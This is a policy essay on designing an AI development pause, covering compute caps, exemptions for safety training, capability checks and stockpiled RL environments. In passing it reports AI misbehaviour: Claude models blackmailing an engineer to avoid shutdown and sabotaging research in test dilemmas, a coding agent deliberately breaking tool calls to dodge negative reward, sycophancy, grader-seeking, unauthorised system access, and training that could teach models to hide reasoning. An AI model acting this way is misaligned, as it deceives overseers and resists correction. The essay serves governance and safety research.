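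But writing facts into weights damages other knowledge. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small model twenty invented facts, one after another. After the last one, the model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly if the training data had repeated each fact in the same words, and 46% if the examples had varied. The wording used for later facts mattered far more than how the model had learned the earlier one. The original model answered 91% correctly when given the relevant fact in its input, though the marking was more lenient. For a short pause, a developer can therefore handle most new facts by putting documents in the model's input.

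Updating a model can also make it less accurate on facts that haven't changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) updated an 8-billion-parameter model with changes from successive monthly copies of Wikipedia. One self-distillation method lowered the model's score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. An automatic prompt optimiser learned the changed facts best but lowered the score on unchanged ones from 0.32 to 0.26. RL was the only weight-changing method that avoided this trade-off. A regulator therefore can't assume that requiring supervised training for factual updates is safer than allowing RL.

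Forgetting creates two problems for an inspector. Losses in one subject can cancel out gains in another, so an overall index may stay level while a dangerous skill improves. A model that fails every question about a subject may also retain much of what it learned. In the repeated-wording runs, O'Neill and colleagues examined facts on which the model now failed every question. Training had made a plain statement of each fact more probable, and a median of 69% of that increase remained. A developer that reports removing a dangerous ability through an update should have to show that a little extra training doesn't bring it back.

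Correcting a model's refusals can look like giving it new ability. If the reference model refuses 30 of 1,000 test tasks and could have solved 20 of them, correcting the refusals raises the score by 2 percentage points even though the model has gained no new ability. The inspector can find prompts that get the reference model to attempt those tasks, or give it the same small correction before comparing the two versions. The separate limits on dangerous tasks should still apply to what each version does for a user, because newly available help with those tasks matters whether or not the underlying ability is new.

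Training aimed at a model's values can also change its performance elsewhere. Chen and colleagues report results for Snowdon, a version of Qwen3.5-397B that Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London retrained to change its values. Its political neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 85.3 and its long-document score from 53.0 to 74.6, while its score on robustness, a safety measure, fell from 66.7 to 42.2. The long-document gain may come from fixing a fault rather than adding a skill, but it would raise a capability score either way. Thomson Reuters' professional model, Thomson, also improved on tasks outside its main focus, which its developers had not expected, but its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

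Product updates do not always add much ability. Cursor's new Tab model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. It made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

Feedback from users can still teach unwanted habits. Cursor was discarding examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor changed the reward in both cases. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) identifies a more general difficulty, that one user's reply may imply several changes that should each apply only under certain conditions.

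Labeling an update as maintenance can't replace the capability test, but it can justify a faster procedure. An urgent fix could go live immediately if the developer submits the data and both versions to the inspector that day. If the new version later fails the test, the developer would return to the old one and rely on filters until it has a better fix. The test would be necessary even under a very small compute limit, because the limit could still permit a run like *s1*.

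Developers should keep earlier model versions ready to run, because going back to one requires no training. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update released on April 25, 2025 flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollback began three days after the release, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

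## Whether safety training should be exempt

Developers will probably ask for safety training to be exempt from the pause, including runs too large for the general compute allowance, rather than just a fast procedure for urgent fixes.

The best argument for exempting safety training comes from the purpose of a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Scher and colleagues would halt development until researchers have solved critical alignment problems, so a halt that also stopped alignment research might never end. Much of that research consists of training models, because researchers often have to try a training method to learn whether it improves behavior. Models already in use also develop faults that filters can't fix.

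The case against exempting safety training is that the same methods make models more useful. RL that teaches an agent to check its work also helps it finish more jobs. Developers would decide for themselves which training counts as safety, and they can describe almost any improvement as making the model more reliable. Even a genuine change of purpose would be hard to see from outside. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Nothing suggests bad faith, but an inspector would see some of the same people training the same models on the same machines.

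### How far safety and capability overlap

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmark scores with general capability across dozens of models. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and training compute, so a developer could make a model more capable and present the higher safety score as progress on safety. An exemption for any training that raises a safety score would therefore cover a lot of capability training.

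However, a correlation across models doesn't show what one training run does. Larger models may do better on a truthfulness test because they know more facts, while a small fine-tuning run might make a model more truthful without teaching it any facts. More capable models also don't always behave better. In 2026, Anthropic researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4 over the larger Opus 4 to write examples of good behavior, because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehavior they were trying to remove.

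Evidence from individual runs is more favorable to an exemption. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce one fault at a time, such as deception, flattery or giving in to jailbreaks. Across ten faults, the best methods significantly reduced the fault and largely preserved general capability. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to multi-turn audits, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also did better than 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

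The researchers were guarding against lost capability, whereas an inspector during a pause would be looking for gains. Their result still suggests that a lot of safety training can leave general ability roughly unchanged. But the search procedure is not specific to safety. If someone replaced the deception benchmark with a programming benchmark, the same agents could search for ways to improve a model's programming. Exempting the procedure would let a developer refine it throughout the pause.

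Other safety runs do change capability, as the gain on long documents by Thomson Reuters' Snowdon suggests. The overlap seems to depend on the training run, so a regulator has to measure it. *Safetywashing* proposed defining safety research as research toward goals that are empirically separable from general capability. During a pause, an inspector could apply that definition by comparing the new version with the reference checkpoint. But the definition would exclude some of the most valuable safety work, such as training a model to notice its own mistakes, because that also makes the model more capable.

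### Training that carries over to new situations

An exemption also has to make models safer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers think this happened mainly because most of the models' safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own.

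Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on examples of the model not misbehaving in about 10,000 situations much like the test. Average misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such examples.

Training on another dataset produced the same result with only 3 million tokens. In its conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. They involved no tools and no threat to the model, so the data differed greatly from the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and misbehavior was 19% without that step.

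Training on test-like cases and training on ethical advice gave similar scores on the original test. In separate audits of the model's general behavior, training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehavior, while the model trained on ethical advice had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

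If a developer can qualify for an exemption by improving its score on a named safety test, it has an incentive to train on cases like those in the test. The score will improve, but the model may be no safer elsewhere, and the test will be much less useful for detecting unsafe behavior. Inspectors should therefore judge safety training with audits the developer hasn't seen.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution survived later RL. But they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, had no systematic evidence about larger ones, and don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in RL environments that reward cheating.

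Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was less encouraging about Anthropic's current models. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This supports an exemption, because developers need more research on how to train models safely, but it also supports the case against one, because a regulator can't assume that a run described as safety training will make a model safe.

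Lindsey also describes safety work that needs no exemption because it doesn't require changing a model's weights. His team is developing ways to monitor a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it works, and researchers can study these in a model whose weights are frozen. The work has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so the reasoning it does write is a less complete record of how it reached an answer.

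### How much compute safety experiments need

An exemption matters only for runs that exceed the general allowance. The table estimates how much compute these experiments would take on a model with 100 billion active parameters, compared with a post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP. Anthropic does not disclose the sizes of the models it used.

| Training | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
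| Ethical advice | 3 million | 1.8 × 10^18 | 0.002% |
| Fictional stories about well-behaved AIs | 30 million | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.02% |
| Test-like dilemmas, largest set | 85 million | 5.1 × 10^19 | 0.05% |

Writing the examples in the ethical-advice set would take another 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP if Claude processed 20 tokens, including discarded drafts, for every token it kept. The total would still be about 1/7,000 of the cap.

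The automated researchers trained their target model for about 30 minutes per attempt on one Nvidia H200 chip. At a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, each attempt took at most 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, so the cap would allow about 55,000 attempts. Attempts on a frontier model would take more compute, but a laboratory could still run thousands of them.

Most published alignment experiments of this kind therefore need an exemption only if the pause bans all fine-tuning, not if it just caps compute. Large RL runs need one even under a compute cap, and they are also the runs in which safety and capability are hardest to separate.

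### Negotiated exceptions

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows exceptions, each of which the United States or China can veto, and a large safety run could go ahead under one. Small runs would not need an exception, since they fall below even the reporting threshold. Someone other than the developer would decide whether to grant an exception, which deals with the worst problem of a safety label.

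The drawbacks are delay and political interference. Either country could block a useful experiment because it suspected the other's motives. The draft also restricts research that advances toward superintelligence, however little compute it uses, so even a small experiment could break the rules if its main result was a better training algorithm.

### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

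Lifland and colleagues expect regulators to struggle to separate safety research from capabilities research, because most projects will mix the two and the company knows far more than the regulator does. They would require each frontier company to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety research that it publishes, or to donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. The auditor would check that the company published the work and wouldn't have to classify it as safety or capabilities research.

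The incentive comes from competition, because a company that used this compute to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. The compute share would start at about 5%, which would be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Once the rules seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, the government could raise the share to perhaps 25%.

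Companies would have to publish all results and most code. The government could approve exceptions in advance, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see everything and make sure the company published any capability progress. Without these exceptions, a company might keep its best models and production code out of safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant.

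This is a good design for slowing an industry, but it is weaker in a pause. A published improvement gives no company a lead, but it still makes every company's models better, and foreign developers outside the pause can read it too. The share also allows much more training than a cap on each model. A company with 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, could use a quarter of them at 20% utilisation to do 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training a month, which is 13 times the post-training cap.

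Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a safety minimum would be desirable in a pause but would make it more complicated. Their simplest pause allows companies only to serve customers, which rules out safety training. In modelling the 25% share, they assume that it would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% of compute spent directly on capabilities. No published measurement shows whether this ratio of one fifth is about right.

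They also consider a safety share without compulsory publication. Auditors would check that the company used the compute for safety and estimate how much its frontier models would gain from any capability insights. The regulator would then adjust the share. This would protect trade secrets, but it would require the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

### Waiting before a new model helps with research

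Anthropic's trial restricts the use of a new model but not its training. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving future models' capabilities, though it can still use it for safety research. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay prevents the tightest version of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one, and gives people more time to study the new model first. The company calls the period an experiment and may lengthen it.

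Amodei also wants a legal version, which Häggström (2026) reproduces in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. It would bar a model with significantly greater capabilities from helping to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time this would gain.

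| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 days for Lifland | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Häggström assumes six more generations of models and no progress during each 14-day wait. This gives a total delay of 84 days, and Häggström still finds the offer badly inadequate.

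Lifland likes waiting periods but wants longer ones. An earlier proposal he co-wrote suggested perhaps nine months. He thinks the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay dangerous capabilities more than the company's six-week pretraining delay. His larger disagreement is with Amodei's view that a pause is undesirable. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, because he doubts that a year or two is enough to learn how to align superintelligence.

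Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the plan's underlying assumption that good choices and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He says Amodei asserts this without argument, and he considers even Anthropic's best safety standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, a developer's own opinion that a run is safe, or useful for safety, should count for little in deciding whether to exempt it.

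The wait applies to research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so somebody has to judge what each project is for. Lifland and colleagues would have auditors examine what a model is doing. Ideally, they would exempt safety research, testing and monitoring from the wait, but they would drop these exemptions if the exemptions made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

The wait would seldom apply during a training pause, because few new models would advance the frontier. It could still be useful for exempt runs. The regulator could let safety researchers train and study a model on condition that nobody uses it for capability research until the pause ends.

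### Three cases

Suppose three developers ask to do safety training on a frontier model with 100 billion active parameters. The compute figures follow the counting rule above, and the details of the runs are invented.

| | Refusing bioweapon requests | Reporting its own errors | Honest long-running agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens | 100,000 rollouts of 20,000 tokens | 1 million rollouts of 1 million tokens |
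| Compute | 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP | 2 × 10^21 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Draft treaty | No report needed | No report needed | Banned without an exception |
| Published safety share | Permitted, but some data must stay secret | Permitted | Permitted if the share is large enough |
| 14-day wait | Doesn't restrict the training | Doesn't restrict the training | Doesn't restrict the training |
| Cap with capability check | Passes easily | May fail the check | Exceeds the cap |

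Training a model to refuse bioweapon requests needs no exemption, because the run takes about 0.01% of the cap and should not make the model more capable. The developer does need permission to keep its training examples private, since a collection of realistic requests and partial answers could help an attacker. The inspector should also check that the model still answers ordinary biology questions, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on a test of refusals.

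Training a model to **report its errors** fits easily under the compute cap but may raise capability. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks. After training, it notices 20 of its 40 failures, retries those tasks and completes 10 of them, raising its total to 70. At the earlier conversion of 1.5 percentage points per index point, that gain equals about 6.7 index points, more than three times the 2-point allowance.

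A narrower run might keep most of the safety benefit. The developer could take finished attempts from the frozen reference checkpoint and train the model only on the report at the end of each, excluding the tokens for the work itself. An inspector could confirm this from the training code. But a user could paste the report back in and ask for another attempt, so the capability check should let both the reference checkpoint and the new version retry with their own reports. If the new version still gains too much capability, the developer could keep it for research or train a separate, smaller model to look for errors.

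Training **honest long-running agents** is the case where a developer would really need an exemption. Generating 10^12 tokens takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer trains on a quarter of them, the updates take 1.5 × 10^23, and running a judge as large as the model over all the tokens takes another 2 × 10^23. The total of 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP is about as much as DeepSeek used for R1's RL. With a quarter of its 10,000 chips, the company in the earlier example could finish the run in about 13 days at 20% utilisation, or seven weeks at 5%.

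Choosing a better reward can't prevent a safety training run from also training capabilities. Suppose the grader gives a point whenever the agent's final report matches what it did. An agent could earn full marks by doing nothing and saying so. To prevent this, the developer has to reward finished work as well, which gives the agent practice at completing long tasks. The run could also teach the agent to seek the grader's approval, as RL appears to have done with o3.

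Kutasov and colleagues give a reason to want such runs anyway. They found that more varied safety environments improved models' behavior in unfamiliar situations, and they warn that safety training has to keep up as developers add new kinds of capability training. A pause weakens that argument somewhat, because capability training stops too, but models already in service still have whatever gaps they had when the pause began.

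### A licence for the large runs

A general exemption would mostly help the third kind of run, which is the one a regulator has most reason to worry about. It would be better to let small safety runs use the ordinary allowance and to license large ones individually, on these terms:

1. An outside body approves the run before it starts. The developer must explain why a smaller model could not answer the same question. With 10 billion active parameters and a judge of the same size, the third run would take 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP and fit under the cap.
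2. The capability check still applies before anyone uses the new version in a product. If it fails, researchers may study it on sealed machines, but nobody may use it, its rollouts or its environments to improve other models' capabilities during the pause.
3. Inspectors judge the safety benefit with private audits that differ from the training, and compare the result with the reference checkpoint.
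4. The developer publishes what it learned about safety. Inspectors decide which dangerous data and capability methods stay private.

The second condition reverses part of the publication rule proposed by Lifland and colleagues, who want companies to publish capability progress so that nobody gains an advantage from it. In a pause, keeping that progress locked away seems safer, although the developer's staff will remember what worked.

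Some licensed runs will have to use frontier models, because small models can't settle every question. The automated researchers' fixes carried over to models 4.7 times larger, but a frontier model may be much larger than that, and may recognise that it is being tested when a small model would not. The regulator should limit how many of these runs each developer gets, since ten licensed runs of the third kind would use 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 55 times the ordinary cap.

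## Building environments and reward models during a pause

A developer can obey every limit on training and still spend the pause preparing for its end by writing tasks and graders, hiring experts, training reward models and testing new algorithms on small models. Little of this changes a frontier model's weights, but it can make the first training run after the pause far more productive than the last one before it. This buildup of unused progress is called an overhang.

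### How developers build an environment

Programming environments are the easiest to build in bulk because public code repositories already contain the raw material. SemiAnalysis describes the method behind SWE-rebench, a public set of programming tasks, and expects the large labs to automate environment building in a similar way.

1. The pipeline collects about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 30,000 projects.
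2. It keeps those that fixed a well-described problem, that the project accepted and that came with tests.
3. A language model reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing the software.
4. The pipeline runs the tests before and after the human programmer's fix. At least one test must fail before the fix, every failing test must pass after it, and nothing that worked may break.

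Only 21,336 tasks survive, under 5% of the original number. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

Office work has no such archive, so developers pay programmers to copy a website or application, and pay accountants, doctors or lawyers to write the tasks, expected answers and grading rubrics. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter, and most of the prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000 and a good copy of the messaging program Slack about $300,000, though one copy can support hundreds of tasks.

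Each task then needs tuning. Buyers often want the model to succeed on at least 2% or 3% of attempts, so that RL has something to reinforce. The grader also needs many rounds of revision to prevent reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking what they wrote.

Companies rarely disclose how many environments they have. Anthropic has thousands, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply to OpenAI. SemiAnalysis believes that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, and counts more than 35 startups that sell environments. By September 2025, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each.

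### Which preparation is training

The compute figures below use the counting rule proposed earlier. The job sizes are invented, and the model has 100 billion active parameters in every row except the last.

| Activity | Does it train a model? | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks, graders and rubrics | No | Almost none if people do it |
| Collecting experts' solutions | No | None |
| Checking the difficulty of 20,000 tasks with 128 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each | No | 5 × 10^21 FLOP |
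| Training a reward model on 1 million pairs of 1,000-token answers | Yes | 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Testing an RL algorithm on an 8-billion-parameter model with 100,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens | Yes | 6 × 10^19 FLOP |

All of these would fit under a post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP, and none would reach the 10^22 FLOP at which a developer has to declare a run. The difficulty check may not count during the pause. The rule counts rollouts only if they contribute to a change in weights, and the developer might not train on these tasks until later. A drafter could close that gap by requiring the check to be counted when it is run.

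A pause should treat reward models like any other model a developer trains. If a reward model starts as a copy of a reference checkpoint, its training should count against that checkpoint's allowance. Otherwise a developer could train a very capable model and call it a reward model.

The cap restricts the use of environments much more than their construction. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that RL takes about $2,400 of compute per task. At MIRI's prices, 10^23 FLOP costs roughly $100,000, which is enough for about 40 tasks, or perhaps 400 if the chips run at the low utilisation typical of RL. A company could therefore build hundreds of thousands of tasks during a year-long pause but train on almost none of them.

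### A simple model of overhang

Suppose a company's best model normally gains one index point a month, slightly less than the open-weight frontier gained in Ivanov's data. A pause freezes the model for twelve months. Preparation at full speed stores up one point of possible improvement a month, and preparation at half speed stores up half a point. When the pause ends, ordinary progress resumes, and the company also takes three months to apply all the stored improvement to its model.

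| Preparation during the pause | Stock after 12 months | Gain in the next 3 months | Pace compared with normal | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 12 points | 15 points | 5 times | None |
| Half speed | 6 points | 9 points | 3 times | 6 months |
| Zero | 0 points | 3 points | Normal | 12 months |

Even in the full-speed case, the pause delays some models. The company would have gained its sixth point in month 6 without a pause, but instead gains it 1.2 months after the restart, about seven months late. The delay shrinks to 2.4 months at the twelfth point and disappears at the fifteenth.

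The three months are a guess, but a reasonable one given the prices above. Training on 500,000 tasks at $2,400 of compute each would cost $1.2 billion, or about 23 days of OpenAI's projected research compute for 2026, which Barber and Denain put at $19 billion. If the tasks were priced at only $200 each, the same $1 billion would buy 5 million of them, and training on them all would take more than seven months.

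Nobody has measured how fast preparation would proceed during a pause. Ivanov's finding that open models improve about half as fast at fixed perplexity can't be used to estimate it, because that finding concerns progress that developers put to use. Preparation could be slow because researchers learn a lot from large runs, which the pause would stop. It could also be faster than usual. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. In September 2025, Redwood Research thought it unlikely that a supply of much better environments would produce a sudden jump in ability.

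### When an overhang does harm

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project modelled AI capabilities under different limits and concluded that almost every way of slowing AI builds up potential for faster progress later. Under a cap on capability, companies accumulate unused algorithms. If someone lifts or breaks the cap, a company could very quickly return to something close to the original trend. A limit on perplexity alone builds up slightly less of this potential, because post-training continues. If a rule moves compute from research to customers, progress spikes when the compute moves back. Rules that make companies wait before using new models leave them with a stock of finished models.

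The limits also slow progress at different stages. Lifland and colleagues modelled a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research, and compared it with requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and safety. In their model, progress under the age rule is faster at low capability levels and slower at high levels, where they think extra time is most valuable.

Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a pause harmful overall only if the faster progress afterward outweighs the time gained from the pause. In some cases nobody releases the stock all at once, because the limits last or governments lift them gradually.

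In the full-speed case above, the company has a year to improve its security and monitoring, then gains 15 points in three months. If it needs a month to test and secure each 3-point step, the five steps require five months of work but arrive in three. The year still helps if the company can do most of that work in advance on the frozen model, but it helps much less if each new model has faults that nobody could have found in the previous one. Leicht calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position.

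The stock can also do harm before the pause ends. Larsen and colleagues warn that unused algorithms can leak or be stolen, which would speed up developers outside the pause. A company with a large stock also has more to gain from leaving the agreement early.

### Whether a rule can limit research

The obvious way to limit preparation is to restrict the compute available for experiments. To test how well this might have worked in the past, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. Either a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips or a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

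Some of the most important ideas took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250 of the threshold for reporting under MIRI's draft treaty. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount, many because they do the same calculation more efficiently and so can be tested without a long training run.

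These figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so the true amounts of compute were higher. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the total grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap would then slow research more.

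Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a reason to expect a compute cap to have a larger effect. Some algorithms help far more in large training runs than in small ones. At 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer was worth about a sixfold increase in compute over the design it replaced, and at 10^17 FLOP about 28-fold. Forethought draws on a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which estimates that better pretraining algorithms were worth a 21,400-fold increase in compute between 2017 and 2025. If runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, almost all of it from the Transformer.

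So efficiency at a fixed scale doubled about every 13 months rather than every seven, which is a factor of 1.9 a year instead of the factor of three that MIRI cites. After two years, a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would be as effective as a run of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, compared with 9 × 10^24 FLOP at MIRI's rate. Forethought concludes that a firm cap on training would work better than people had thought, and that there is less need to ban research as well.

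The same property makes the restart more dangerous. A method that gives a 3x gain in a small test might give a 100x gain when companies can use it at full scale, so small tests could make an overhang look harmless.

RL methods may be harder to restrain than pretraining methods. Barnett did not study them, but he notes that post-training has generally used much less compute, so its innovations may also take less compute to develop. Forethought thinks RL on checkable answers probably works better at scale, since small models succeed too rarely to learn much and level off sooner, but it finds no conclusive evidence. Even if RL does work better at scale, part of the scale that matters is the size and quality of the base model, and a paused company already has a frontier model to experiment on. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating 10,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each and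 training on them takes about 8 × 10^19 FLOP. RL researchers under a compute cap might therefore still see which ideas work at the frontier, while pretraining researchers would not.

MIRI would therefore restrict research directly. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, would prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would look for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and other methods. They could not rely on monitoring hardware, because the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, twice as many chips as in Barnett's test. MIRI itself calls such a ban "controversial and normally a bad idea", as quoted by Forethought.

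The AI Futures Project has milder proposals. Larsen and colleagues would favor a perplexity limit much more strongly if it also restricted unused algorithmic progress, starting with pretraining algorithms. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on capabilities compute would cover experiments, generating and filtering data, and any AI systems that help with these tasks, so it would slow a company that has AI agents write its environments.

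A pause would not affect people writing training tasks on laptops. Even under the strictest pause that Lifland and colleagues describe, in which companies use all their compute to serve customers, a company could stockpile data for later use and its engineers could keep making models cheaper to run. The group would have companies promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and would rely on auditors and whistleblowers to catch companies that broke the promise.

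A ban on task-writing would be easy to evade and could also block legitimate work. An accountant's set of problems with worked answers could be an RL environment, a safety test or an exam for human trainees, and an inspector couldn't tell which from the file.

### Why some preparation should continue

Environments can be used to test models as well as train them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees estimated that customers request RL environments 10 to 20 times as often as they request benchmarks, but the same replica of an office program can be used for both. An inspector who has to write thousands of private tasks for a capability check would benefit from an industry that knows how to make them.

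Better graders could also make models safer. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan says there is evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses several incidents from that summer, including three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. RL could easily teach that willingness if a grader rewards finishing the task and ignores how the model did it.

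Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* identifies poor grading of hard-to-check tasks as the main cause of much of today's misbehavior, though its author isn't sure how much would remain if developers perfected the incentives. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how some of Anthropic's environments exposed the model's written reasoning to the training process, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. The author speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all.

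A pause is a good time to check training environments for faulty graders. If a company has 5,000 environments and each takes two working days to inspect, 40 people could finish in a year. If the rules forbade all work on environments, the company would resume training with the same faulty graders.

Unfortunately, repairing graders adds to the overhang too. Training against a grader that a model can't cheat improves the intended skill more, so the first run after the pause will gain more from a repaired grader.

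### Disclosure, shared environments and a gradual restart

**Disclosure** is the easiest rule to adopt. Larsen and Dean suggest that each company publish a report every two weeks on how it uses its compute, with short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities. To cover preparation, the report would also need figures that don't depend on compute, such as the number of tasks in each field and the money spent on suppliers and contractors. The regulator could then estimate the stock, but the rule would not reduce it. Some companies build environments themselves partly to keep their priorities secret, so the detailed figures should go only to the regulator.

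**Sharing environments with evaluators** reveals more. An evaluator can search for ways to cheat each grader and run the frozen reference checkpoint on the new tasks. If the checkpoint solves 5% of a large set of AI research tasks, the tasks are about the right difficulty for it to learn a lot from them, and the regulator should expect a jump in that skill after the pause. If it solves 70%, it has little left to learn from the set. The evaluator still needs private tasks for the capability check, since the developer will eventually train on the shared ones. Companies should not have to share environments with each other. Exclusive contracts cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones, which suggests how much an advantage in environments is worth, and pooling them would give every company the combined stock.

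Neither rule slows the release of the stock, so a pause also needs **a gradual restart**. Limiting compute would work poorly, because preparation is meant to get more from each FLOP. The regulator will already know how to measure gains over the reference checkpoint, so it could limit those instead and raise the limit on a schedule.

Suppose the company in the worked model may gain at most 1.5 points a month after the pause. New progress adds one point a month, which leaves room for half a point a month from its stored points. If it had prepared at full speed, it would take two years to use up its 12 stored points. Preparing at half speed would reduce this to one year. If the limit were one point a month, the company would never catch up, and the twelve-month delay would last as long as the limit did. Each increase should also depend on the previous model passing its safety and security tests,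 so that a fault can stop further increases.

A gradual restart works best if the regulator announces it before the pause begins. A company that knows it can't release its stock of environments quickly has less reason to spend $1 billion building one, and more reason to use the time to repair the environments it has. But a company that left the agreement could ignore the schedule and release its whole stock within months, so the regulator should monitor the size of each company's stock throughout the pause.
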